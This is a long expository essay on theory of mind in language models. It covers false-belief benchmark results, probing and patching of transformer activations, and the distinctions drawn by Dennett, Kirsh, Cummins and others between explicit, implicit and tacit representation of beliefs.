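# Explicit, implicit and tacit representation of other agents' beliefs in neural networks

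## What it is to track another's belief, and where a transformer could hold it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and wishes, to other agents and to predict from those states what the agents will do. In its best-known test, a child hears a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who gives the marble's actual location gets it wrong. This is a false-belief task, a story in which a character's belief has gone out of date, followed by a question whose correct answer depends on that belief.

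Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the method in 1983, using puppets. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used it to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Children understand the story from about the age of four. According to Leslie (1994), they do so by attributing a false belief to Sally and predicting her behaviour from it. Attributing the belief means representing that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

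Large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting its next word, now answer such questions too, though not necessarily in Leslie's way. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) sets out three candidate explanations: machinery specialised for other minds, memory of the many false-belief stories in the training text, or general machinery for keeping track of situations that is not specific to minds. There is also a question of form. A model might store Sally's belief as the story goes along, derive it only when asked, or contain nothing that stands for the belief and merely work in a way that yields the right answer. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Kirsh drew distinctions of this kind long before language models existed.

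### How well current models answer

The leading models almost never make mistakes on the textbook story. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 three versions of it and three stories about what one character thinks another thinks, and all three models scored 100%. Models score lower on harder stories. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, wrote stories in which people come and go, deceive and misreport. In September 2026 they tested four models, which had to answer in their own words without extended reasoning. On questions about one character's belief, GPT-6 Sol scored 92.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%, and the mean of the four models was 73.5%. On four-layer questions (where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?), the mean was 20.0%.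 On the prose versions of the stories, a prompt to think step by step raised accuracy on one-character questions to 90.3%, and extended reasoning raised it on four-layer questions to 60.5%. Offering seven answer options also helped some models. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's score across all the prose questions from 34.0% to 92.4%, but slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Twenty people who could not reread the stories scored 58.3% on one-character questions and 6.7% on four-layer questions, so a low score on these stories is poor evidence that a model lacks theory of mind.

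The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, but the objection to them still applies. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski found GPT-4 did as well as six-year-olds on forty hand-written tasks, and that Tomer Ullman showed GPT-3.5 failing once small changes removed the false belief, for instance by making a mislabelled bag transparent. Newer models cope with most such changes, but de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones and still found two kinds that nearly every model failed. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it to a suitcase and goes out too, and Adu returns. Claude treated this as the classic test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The graders marked that wrong, presumably because the flower is in plain sight when Adu walks in. A model can answer the standard story correctly by following its template, so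 a right answer does not show that the model tracked the character's belief.

### The representationalist standard

Representationalism is the view that having an attitude such as a belief consists in having an inner representation with that content, used in the right way. On this view, a transformer tracks Sally's belief only if it has an inner state whose content is that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and that state helps produce the answer because of that content. A state that means only "the marble is in the basket" is not enough, because it isn't about Sally. Nor is a state with the right content that plays no part in producing the answer.

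What counts as the right way is less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions readiness for use in relevant inferences and in deliberation about means to ends, which is more than readiness to answer direct questions. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by placing models as agents in a simulated household, where each agent has private information and can send few messages. On the hard half of the tasks, seven models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about a partner's knowledge, but no model completed any task in all three of its attempts. The generator built those tasks largely from earlier failures, so the lack of consistent success is partly by design. On the easier half, Gemini Pro succeeded in 39.2% of its attempts at the tasks but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions. Models can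 evidently be better at reporting what a partner knows than at acting on it, or the reverse, so a theory that ties representation to use has to say which use it means.

Dispositionalists reject this standard because they think that to believe something is to be disposed to speak and act as though it were true. Inner workings matter only as far as they support that pattern. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and seems to have ordinary beliefs about tax deadlines whatever is in his head. The form in which a network holds Sally's belief is therefore an engineering detail for dispositionalists, while for representationalists it determines whether the network tracks her belief. Some would add that the representation has to be explicit.

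### Content, vehicle and dormant states

A representation's content is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries that content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for people who study the insides of neural networks, points out that the field's popular term "feature" is used for both. It can mean the fur on an animal or the part of the network that responds to fur. The distinction matters in Sally's case. A researcher could find numbers in a network that change when the marble starts out in a different place, and so have a candidate vehicle, without knowing whether those numbers represent a belief of Sally's or only that the word "basket" came up early in the story.

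States can also be occurrent, meaning active in the system now, or dispositional, meaning available to become active under suitable conditions. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, Eve's belief that birds are cute is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and has the thought in mind, and dispositional the rest of the time. A dispositional state can still have a vehicle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and recalls it when a video about molluscs comes on. On the representationalist account, a marker of that fact was in Kai's memory throughout.

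### Places in a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, has 48 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score every possible next token. Information about Sally's belief could be in several places along the way.

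The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they do not change when a user types in a story. They therefore cannot record that the Sally in that story thinks the marble is in the basket. They can embody something general, such as that people who miss an event do not learn of it. They can also hold memorised stories, including some about a girl called Sally.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes for one input. The most important of them form the residual stream, the running vector at each word position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer that receives the vector *x* at some position outputs *x* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is what its attention heads bring in from other positions and *m* is what the rest of the layer computes at that position. Because layers only add to the stream, layer 40 can still use something written at layer 10. A pattern in the stream at the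 question's last word, with the content that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, would be an occurrent state and the most straightforward kind of vehicle for a representationalist.

The model also keeps activations from earlier words, and these can go unused until they are needed at a later word, much as Kai's fact about snails did. Each position in this kind of model can use information only from positions before it. When the network processes "basket" in the first sentence, Anne has not yet moved the marble, so the activations at that word can encode where Sally put it but not that her belief is out of date. Only activations at positions after the move can encode that. The network also processes the story before it reaches the question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that training therefore favours storing information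 at particular words in a form that later positions can use.

A transformer uses attention heads to find information at one word position and move it to another. At the current position, a head forms a vector *q*, the query, and compares it with a vector *k*, the key, at each earlier position. The larger the product *q*·*k*, the more information the head brings over from that position. Suppose a head at the question takes information from "basket" when the question is where Sally thinks the marble is, and from "box" when the question is where the marble really is. The difference between belief and reality would then lie in where the head takes its information from, and the model might have no standing record of Sally's belief. It is hard to say whether selecting a source in this way counts as a vehicle for a belief.

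Finally, a transformer can hold a belief attribution in text it has written itself. Models that reason before answering produce sentences about who saw what, and those sentences become part of the input for every later word. Claude's reasoning on the flower story noted that Adu did not know what had happened while he was away. This belief attribution, written in plain English, led to the answer that the graders marked wrong.

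### Reading and altering activations

Researchers use two main tools to look for belief information in activations. One is the linear probe, a weighted sum trained to read a property off a network's activations. The experimenter runs many stories through the model, records the activation vector *h* at a chosen place, and labels each story by where the character believes the object is. A standard fitting procedure then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w*·*h* + *b* positive for "basket" and negative for "box", and the experimenter tests this rule on new stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Zhu and colleagues trained such probes in 2024 on the attention heads of two models with seven billion parameters each. They trained one set of probes for the character's belief and another for the true state of the world.

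A successful probe shows that the information is present and that a simple rule can extract it. But if belief and reality agree in every story, a probe for one is equally a probe for the other. Even in stories where they disagree, the probe may be picking out whichever container came first in the story. A failed probe proves little, since the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

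The larger gap is between the information present in a model and the information it uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state *R* in a system to represent a feature *z*: *R* carries information about *z*; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour towards *z* that survives small changes in circumstances; and *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The first condition requires the mutual information *I*(*R*; *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*), where *H* measures uncertainty, to be above zero, so that knowing either *R* or *z* reduces uncertainty about the other. Almost anything meets this condition. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so on Yetman's account the map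 does not represent it. A probe gives evidence about the first condition but does not test the causal ones.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the model's answer changes. Prakash and colleagues gave a model pairs of short stories about people filling containers with drinks. The character in the question was missing from the first story, so the right answer was "unknown", but appeared in the second. They copied the vector at one word position and one layer from the second run into the first, and checked whether the answer switched to a drink such as "beer". By repeating this for every layer and for the key words, they could trace where the deciding information was at each stage. Sahin and colleagues patch on a finer scale, replacing the output of one attention head at a time.

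Experimenters can also swap part of a vector. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave a model the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" and asked what Anna thinks. They then copied in one small slice of the activations from a matching item about red, and the answer changed from blue to red. The slice therefore affects the answer, but the result would be the same if it carried only a colour and not anyone's belief about it. Steele and colleagues also warn that a search for a slice that changes the answer may find one that works under the swap but has no such role when the model runs normally. They therefore compare each slice with random slices of the same size and test it on questions it was not fitted to.

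Both tools need access to a model's internals, which companies do not provide for their best systems. Nearly all the evidence about mechanism therefore comes from open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are smaller or older than the models with the highest scores.

### Two meanings of "explicit"

Philosophers and psychologists use "explicit" and "implicit" for two different contrasts. In the first, which Drayson describes in *The fragmented mind*, a mental state is explicit if the person can put its content into a sentence when prompted, and implicit otherwise. For example, someone who plays "Moon River" on the piano knows how it goes but may be unable to say what they know. The second contrast is about whether the system contains a vehicle, something that carries the content. Drayson separates the two by distinguishing what we attribute to a whole person from what we attribute to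 part of their information-processing machinery.

Neither kind of explicitness guarantees the other. A vision scientist may explain a child's depth perception by states in the visual system that carry information about the difference between the two eyes' images, although the child has no concept of that difference and could not report it. A language model will readily produce the sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", which is explicit in the sense of report, but it may have had no state with that content before it produced the words. If being able to report the belief were enough, every model that passes the test would represent Sally's belief explicitly, and there would be nothing left to investigate. From here on, the terms apply to vehicles, so a belief attribution is explicit when something present in the system carries it and the system can read it, whether or not the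 system can report it.

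## Dennett's distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett drew his distinction in *Styles of Mental Representation*, a 1983 essay that he reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He looked at the ways computers hold information, hoping to find the same ways in people. According to Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dennett thought that cognitive science paid too much attention to explicit representations, perhaps because those are the ones programmers deal with.

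### Explicit and implicit

Dennett's definition of explicit representation, as Chandler (2000) quotes it in *On Being Inexplicit*, has three conditions. A physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, must exist in "the functionally relevant place in the system", the object must have an interpretation that gives it meaning, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it. David Kirsh later argued that how long the reading takes also matters.

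Information is explicit only for a system that can read it, so it can be explicit for one system and not for another on the same machine. Cummins (1986) gives an example in *Inexplicit Information*. A chess program's file on disk lists all its rules in meaningful symbols. The chess program never reads that file, but another program, the interpreter, reads it and carries out its instructions. The rules are therefore explicit for the interpreter and not for the chess program. The positions of the pieces are explicit for the chess program, which writes them down after each move and consults them later.

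In Dennett's sense, a system implicitly represents any information that follows logically from what it represents explicitly. In Spitzer's example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. This definition is so broad that someone who has memorised Euclid's axioms implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has proved.

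Chandler doubts that implicit information can explain behaviour on its own. In one of Dennett's examples, four people store different information about a murder in Trafalgar Square, but each person's information implies the same proposition, and all four give the same answer when asked whether that proposition is true. Chandler replies that they agree because each of them can work the proposition out when prompted. If one of them could not, the implication would make no difference to that person's answer.

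### Implied and derivable

Dennett used a separate term, "potentially explicit", for information that a system can derive from what it stores. Much of this information is also implied by what the system stores, but M. P. Smith pointed out in a 1988 commentary on Dennett's book that information can be implied without being derivable, and vice versa. Smith's evidence came from Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers a query by searching for a proof.

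Standard Prolog can fail to find things that follow from its facts and rules, because of the order in which it searches. Suppose a program contains the fact that Ann is Bob's parent and these two rules:

1. X is an ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y.
2. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y.

The fact and rule 2 together imply that Ann is Bob's ancestor. But Prolog tries rule 1 first and exhausts it before turning to rule 2. Rule 1 requires it to find someone who has Ann as an ancestor. To find that person, it applies rule 1 again, which requires the same search. It therefore never reaches rule 2, and the program cannot derive the information even though it is implicit.

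A Prolog program can also derive things that its facts and rules do not imply. To add 3 and 4, the program passes the numbers to a built-in routine, which returns 7. Its facts and rules include no axioms of arithmetic, so they do not imply that 3 + 4 = 7, which means the sum is not implicit even though the program can derive it.

Smith added that a theorist can narrow the gap by choosing a logic to fit the system, for instance one that counts only what follows in a limited number of steps. Such a logic excludes theorems the system cannot reach, but it yields the sum only if it includes arithmetic.

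### Tacit representation

Dennett explained tacit representation mostly through examples, and he conceded that he had given "only an impressionistic, ostensive definition" of it. His main example is a pocket calculator adding 2 + 2. The calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results. It does not explicitly represent the rules of arithmetic, because it contains no statement of them that it could consult. It does not represent them implicitly either, because nothing it stores implies them. Engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules.

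Spitzer compares this calculator with one that looks up every sum in a table. The table's entry for 2 + 2 would be an explicit representation, because the device would read it to find the answer. The ordinary calculator's circuits produce the answer without anything reading them. Spitzer therefore proposes that a tacit representation is the structure that gives a system an ability, rather than something the system uses as a representation when it exercises that ability.

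Tacit information can also be temporary. Dennett describes an automatic elevator that switches between a program for workdays and another for nights and weekends. On a workday morning, such an elevator might return to the ground floor after every trip, and on a Sunday it might wait wherever its last passenger got out. While the workday program runs, the elevator is in a state that suits workday traffic, but it has no record of how many people are likely to be waiting in the lobby. Dennett calls such a state a transient tacit representation.

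Dennett thought that such states might give way to explicit representations as a system's tasks became more complicated, and Smith's commentary helps explain why. A machine might have many separate routines, each triggered by a particular cue, with no way to share what they detect. If one routine leaves a record that the others can read, the same information can guide many kinds of behaviour, as a person's belief does.

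The elevator is also a hard case for Dennett's definitions. Its switch is a physical object with two positions, and the rest of the machine responds to them. The position could count as an explicit record whose only possible contents are "workday" and "weekend", and the mechanism that responds to it could count as its reader. Smith thinks Dennett must have meant the elevator to contain no representation, but Dennett's definition does not specify how much structure an object needs to count as a symbol, or how reading a switch differs from being affected by it.

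### Why some rules cannot be explicit

Any system that follows rules must have some of them in tacit form. The argument for this goes back to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise tells Achilles that it accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles objects that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees to accept this too, as long as Achilles writes it down as a further premise (C). It now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles objects that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the tortoise has him write that down as premise (D). This can go on for ever. The tortoise never draws the inference, and adding premises cannot make it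 do so.

A computer would run into the same regress if all its rules were explicit. To apply a rule in its memory, the computer has to read it, detect that its condition holds and carry out the action. If it could do this only by consulting a second rule about how to apply the first, it would need a third rule to apply the second. At some point the computer must apply a rule because of how it is built, without consulting another rule. As Cummins observes, a rule in memory does nothing until something passes control to it.

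Even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, among the strongest advocates of explicit representation, accept that some of the rules of a computation must be hardwired because of the regress. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) notes that they exempt the rules from their requirement that everything a mind computes with be explicit.

The regress argument does not establish which rules are tacit, because any particular rule can be explicit if a different, tacit rule is used to apply it. So the argument gives no reason to think that a mind or a network must tacitly hold its knowledge about beliefs, such as the knowledge that people are unaware of what they did not see.

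### The chess program and Cummins's three kinds of inexplicit information

Dennett's best-known example, which predates the essay, is a chess program designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the rival's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But Dennett reported that none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

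Cummins asks where the information about the queen could be if no symbol carries it. He first rules out an uninteresting answer, that the program might contain a rule to adopt, under certain conditions, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those conditions often arose early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the machine would write down the goal of deploying the queen. The goal would be explicit while the program ran, even though the programmer never mentioned the queen. Cummins assumes that the machine never constructs such a goal and describes three other ways it could have the information.

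One is through the flow of control, the order in which a program reaches its instructions. For example, a program that finds faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, though it may not have stored a statement of that fact. A chess program could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move, and that its designer, with the later stages of the game in mind, made it favour aggressive moves. Lesser pieces have few aggressive moves at the start of a game, so the program gets to the queen too soon.

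The information can also be partly in the environment. Cummins imagines giving someone directions to his house that mention only left and right turns and how many intersections and houses to pass. The directions lead to one particular house, but they do not imply where it is, even when combined with the starting address. Someone who also had directions to Paul's house would have to follow both sets, or trace them on a map, to tell whether Paul and Cummins lived in the same place. In the chess version, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until the program can protect its knights only by moving its queen. The queen comes out early because of how those opponents play, although none of the program's tactics are about the queen.

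Finally, the information can be in a rule that the system executes. The program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". A machine running that program would bring out its queen early without reading any statement that it should, and Cummins does not count this as believing that it should.

Changing the circumstances can distinguish some of these cases. Against weaker opponents, the program with poor tactics might never have its queen drawn out, but the program with an instruction about the queen would still follow it. The same check applies to false-belief tasks. A program that always named the first container in the text would pass the classic Sally test, because the basket usually comes first in the story. The information about Sally's belief would then be largely in how people write these stories. The program would fail on a version that described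 Anne's box first.

### Whether tacit representation is representation

Smith's other objection is that Dennett's tacit representation may amount to "representation without representations". In one ordinary sense of the word, Smith has representation in Washington without any symbol of Smith. A computer's arithmetic unit behaves in accordance with the laws of arithmetic because its designers made sure it would, but it no more contains representations of those laws than a flying paper aeroplane contains representations of the laws of aerodynamics.

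Smith continues that if Dennett means this by "tacit", he has left out an important kind of representation, which computer scientists call procedural. A program's rules are separate parts that a programmer can identify and change, unlike anything in the paper aeroplane. But the rules are not among the data the program reads, and they do not follow from those data. In Dennett's scheme, they are therefore neither explicit nor implicit for the program, and they are not tacit either if "tacit" covers only cases like the aeroplane.

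Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine representations. She relies on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Engineers gave the calculator's circuits their function. Spitzer thinks the circuits also have information about how to do arithmetic, in the same everyday sense that a swimmer who knows how to do a flip turn has information about how to do one. This sense may be too loose for her purpose, because the paper aeroplane seems to qualify too. Someone folded it so that it would fly, and the folds enable it to fly.

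Chandler also uses function to answer the objection that planets would tacitly represent Kepler's laws because they follow them. Planets have no function that depends on Kepler's laws, whereas a calculator could not perform its function if the laws of arithmetic were different. Function also helps him decide which rule a system represents. A network that has learned from a limited number of circuits may follow Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) only approximately, so a slightly different rule would describe it more accurately. Chandler says it still tacitly represents Ohm's law, because its function is to give answers that agree with that law.

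On this view, what a network tacitly represents depends partly on its function, so examining the network is not enough to establish it. This makes the view hard to apply to language models, because their initial training rewards them for predicting the next word, and it is not obvious that this gives them the function of representing people's beliefs accurately.

William Ramsey is stricter than Spitzer and Chandler about what counts as a representation. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey concluded that of the things cognitive scientists call representations, only the structured ones in the computational theory of mind remain true to representationalism. Those who disagree with him can still accept that an ordinary calculator has no vehicle for the rules of arithmetic. Its circuits are physical structures, but nothing in the calculator reads them as a statement of the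 rules.

### Three programs that answer the Sally question

Three imaginary programs show how these distinctions apply to beliefs. Each reads the story of Sally and Anne and answers "basket" when asked where Sally will look.

Program A keeps a list of what the characters believe. When it reads the first sentence, it records that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. When Anne moves the marble, A checks its record of who is in the room, finds that Sally is out, and leaves her entry unchanged. To answer the question, it looks up that entry. A represents Sally's belief explicitly before anyone asks about it.

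Program B writes down nothing about beliefs while it reads. It records where the marble started, whether anyone moved it and whether Sally saw the move:

- Sally put the marble in the basket.
- Anne moved the marble to the box.
- Sally did not see the move.

When B is asked the question, it runs a short procedure. If the marble has moved and Sally did not see the move, B writes that Sally believes the marble is where it started. Otherwise, B writes that she believes the marble is where it is now. B then answers from what it has written. Sally's belief is derivable in B before B writes it down, and explicit afterwards.

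Her belief was not implicit in B's records, however. Statements imply a conclusion only if the conclusion is true in every possible situation where the statements are all true. B's three records could all be true without Sally believing that the marble is in the basket. Sally might have forgotten about the marble or guessed what Anne would do, or Anne might have phoned her and confessed.

To get from the records to the belief, B needs a principle: people go on believing that a thing is where they last saw it. For any person *x*, object *o* and place *p*, the principle is

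LastSaw(*x*, *o*, *p*) → Believes(*x*, In(*o*, *p*)).

This principle implies that if Sally last saw the marble in the basket, she believes it is there. Suppose B stored the principle as a statement and had a general procedure for drawing conclusions from its statements. If B also stored that Sally saw where she put the marble and has not seen it anywhere else since, her belief would follow logically from what B stored, and so would be implicit in Dennett's strict sense. But B as first described only executes a procedure that conforms to the principle, without storing the principle itself. Sally's belief is therefore derivable in B but not implicit, like the sum of 3 and 4 in Prolog.

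The stored principle is also false, since people forget things and learn things from others. Sally's belief can still be implicit, because false statements have logical consequences too, but B would be wrong about Sally if Anne had phoned to correct her. If B stored only that people *usually* go on believing what they last saw, the principle would be true but would no longer imply anything definite about Sally. B could instead store a version that lists the exceptions, but it would then also need a record that none of them applied to her.

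Smith's suggestion about choosing a logic could be used to argue that the belief is implicit, but there are two objections. The argument would make the principle about what people last saw one of the logic's rules of inference. B could then execute the principle without storing it as a statement, as Carroll's regress shows every reasoner must do with some rule of inference. The first objection is that the usual rules of logic never lead from true statements to a false one, whatever the statements are about, but this principle can do so whenever someone makes a phone call. The second is that if any procedure a program executes can count as part of its logic, then everything the program can derive is implicit by definition, and the distinction disappears.

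Program C has no entry for Sally's belief and none of B's records. Its makers trained it on thousands of stories, adjusting the strengths of its connections until it gave the right answers. Each word of a new story changes C's state, much as the switch changes the state of Dennett's elevator. After this story, C is in a state that makes it answer "basket" when asked the question. No part of that state stands for where the marble started, whether it moved, what Sally saw or what she believes. Her belief is therefore not explicit in C, and C has no records that imply it or from which C could derive it.

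C can still have two kinds of tacit information. Its connections embody something general, perhaps the principle that people go on believing what they last saw, or a rougher rule that gave the right answers in training. Its state at the end of the story embodies something about this particular Sally, but only until C starts another story.

Dretske's example of tacit belief is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. As Chandler recounts it, the rat has inner states that represent the light and its desire for food, but none that represents that pressing the lever brings food. Dretske says the rat tacitly believes this. He allows tacit beliefs only where they connect states that themselves have content. B's principle meets this condition, because it connects explicit records to an explicit conclusion. It is doubtful whether anything in C does, because C has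 no states with content between the words it reads and the answer it gives.

The three programs give the same answer to the classic story but respond differently to tampering. Suppose an engineer tampers with them after the story ends but before asking the question. If the engineer changes B's third record so that Sally saw the move, B will answer "box". If the engineer changes A's notes so that Sally was in the room when Anne moved the marble, A will still answer "basket", because it has already written its entry for Sally and does not consult the notes again. C has no such record to change.

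## Kirsh's account of explicitness as ease of access

Dennett's definition of explicit representation requires a mechanism that reads the vehicle, but it sets no limit on how much work the reading can take. Kirsh thought the amount of work determined how explicit the information was. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), he describes computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit, and he wanted to state precisely what changes in that process. For example, someone who works out the cube root of 125 starts with a description that picks out the number 5 without being explicitly about it, and ends with the numeral "5".

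### Why print is a misleading model

According to Steiner, Kirsh listed four properties that make the information in printed words seem explicit:

- Location: a word is visible and has a definite place on the page.
- Movability: it keeps its meaning when it appears somewhere else, apart from words such as "here" and "I".
- Definite meaning: there is something in particular that it means.
- Availability: people who know the language grasp its meaning directly, without translating or interpreting it.

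The first three properties concern the word, while availability also concerns the reader. Printed words usually have all four, so people seldom have to ask which of them makes information explicit. Kirsh later gave an example in which the four do not all occur together. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence meaning that police who are policed by police themselves police police. Each word is visible and has a meaning, but most readers cannot extract the meaning of the whole sentence.

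The reverse can happen in a brain or a neural network, which may store a fact across thousands of units that also help to store other facts. Such a fact has no separate location and can't be moved elsewhere with its meaning intact, but the system may still retrieve it at once. Kirsh therefore gave priority to availability, writing that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved", or otherwise put to use.

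### Four conditions and a time limit

Kirsh replaced the four properties of print with four conditions on how a system handles its symbols. In Steiner's summary, they are:

1. The system can easily separate the vehicles from one another.
2. It is trivial for the system to identify each symbol and its meaning.
3. The system can read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol fits within the attention span of whatever operation reads it.
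4. The information that the symbol explicitly encodes depends on which processes it sets off in constant time.

An operation takes constant time if the number of steps has an upper limit that does not rise with the size of the problem. Suppose a program records what each character in a story believes and stores each entry at an address it can compute from the character's name. It can then find Sally's entry in the same few steps whether the story has two characters or two thousand. If it instead searched an unsorted list from the top, it might need *n* steps to find one of *n* entries. Sally's entry could be identical in both versions, but if finding an entry counts as part of reading it, only the first version meets Kirsh's third condition.

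The fourth condition ties a symbol's content to its effects. A researcher might label a network state "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" when the state quickly produces only the word "basket", whichever character the question is about. By this condition, the state explicitly encodes at most something about the basket, and nothing about Sally.

Kirsh also treated explicitness as a matter of degree. The less computation a creature needs to extract information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes that information for that creature. The numeral "5" gives the number directly, the fifth root of 3,125 takes some work, and the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 takes much more. A creature that had memorised the powers of 5 could recall both answers, so for that creature the roots would be almost as explicit as the numeral.

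Dennett's notion of implicit information does not depend on how easily the information can be recovered. In his sense, the easiest theorem of geometry and one that nobody has proved are equally implicit in Euclid's axioms. Kirsh held that if information is prohibitively hard to recover, the system does not necessarily represent it, even implicitly.

The scale can rank two single cases, but the time limit cannot, because any one computation that finishes does so in some fixed number of steps. The limit rules something out only when it is applied to a family of cases that can grow without end.

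### Ease of use and variety of uses

The philosopher Andy Clark built on Kirsh's work in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992). He argued that a code cannot be separated from the processing that uses it, so inspecting a system's inner structures is not enough to settle whether it contains symbols. In a passage that Steiner quotes, Clark proposed that explicitness has two dimensions, how easily the system can use the information and in how many ways.

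A system can be high on one dimension and low on the other. A network might instantly use Sally's belief to predict where she will look, but be unable to use it to predict that she will be surprised when Anne takes the marble out of the box, or to decide what to tell her. A reader of a complicated spy novel may be slow to reconstruct what a character believes, but can then use it for any purpose. The second dimension, breadth of use, is close to the representationalist requirement that a belief be ready for use in inference and planning.

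Kirsh's first condition requires vehicles that the system can tell apart. Clark, as Steiner reads him, drops this requirement, so knowledge stored in a network's weights is explicit if the network can use it easily and in various ways, even though the same weights store many other things. A network could then explicitly represent the principle that people are unaware of what they did not see, without containing a statement of it.

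### Objections from ordinary usage and from physical presence

Robert Hadley replied that Kirsh had not shown the ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" to be seriously confused or inconsistent. He offered definitions meant to preserve most of our strong intuitions about the two words. He also objected that Kirsh's constant-time test is much too strict, because almost no sentence of a natural language would pass it. This is probably because longer sentences take longer to understand, so no single time limit covers them all.

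This objection matters for belief attributions, which are about as complex as sentences and can be nested inside one another. "Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the fridge" takes longer to parse than "Carol thinks the cake is in the fridge". But the sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is surely an explicit statement of what Sally thinks, and a test with the opposite result departs far from the meaning of "explicit". Kirsh could set a limit on parsing time for sentences up to a certain length, though the choice of length would be arbitrary. His scale handles the case better, because it ranks a sentence as less explicit than a numeral but far more explicit than a set of premises from which the reader must derive the sentence's content.

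Steiner objects that Kirsh and Clark have a theory of access, when the question was what information is present. Ease of access depends partly on the system retrieving the information, which is present either way. He gives two cases where he thinks the access theory goes wrong. First, some specialised parts of the mind hold information that other parts cannot reach. This information is physically present and affects behaviour, but it is not explicit under the access theory. Second, the theory counts information as explicit whether a system is accessing it now or merely could, and so loses the distinction between occurrent and dispositional states.

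Both cases are stronger objections to Clark's account than to Kirsh's. A specialised process may read its own information quickly enough to meet a time limit, even though no other process could use that information. Much of the dormant information Steiner has in mind is mixed together in connection weights, so Kirsh's requirement of separable vehicles would already exclude it.

For Steiner, a system explicitly represents a content at a given moment if and only if a distinct physical structure, or vehicle, occurs in it at that moment and has the job of carrying that content. A vehicle can be spread over many neurons, each of which can also belong to other vehicles, and it doesn't need fixed boundaries. It also doesn't need the grammar of a language, which Jerry Fodor had required. "Distinct" means only that the vehicle can be assigned a single content. Steiner therefore excludes total overlap,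 where two vehicles have exactly the same active parts and nothing physical distinguishes them. His main example is connection weights, since the same weights store many general facts at once. He accepts that information stored this way can affect what a system does.

The ban on total overlap needs some care in a transformer, where a layer may use nearly every number in the residual stream to carry many things at once. Suppose a network carries two quantities, *a* and *b*, in two numbers:

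*x*₁ = *a* + *b* and *x*₂ = *a* − *b*.

Both quantities depend on both numbers, so the overlap is total. But half the sum of the numbers is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so a later layer can read either quantity without the other. An engineer can also raise *a* without changing *b* by adding the same amount to both numbers. Researchers call such a pattern across the numbers of a vector a direction. Steiner excluded total overlap on the grounds that no single content could be assigned to the vehicle, but that reason does not apply here. For transformers, it makes more sense to treat directions as the vehicles than sets of units.

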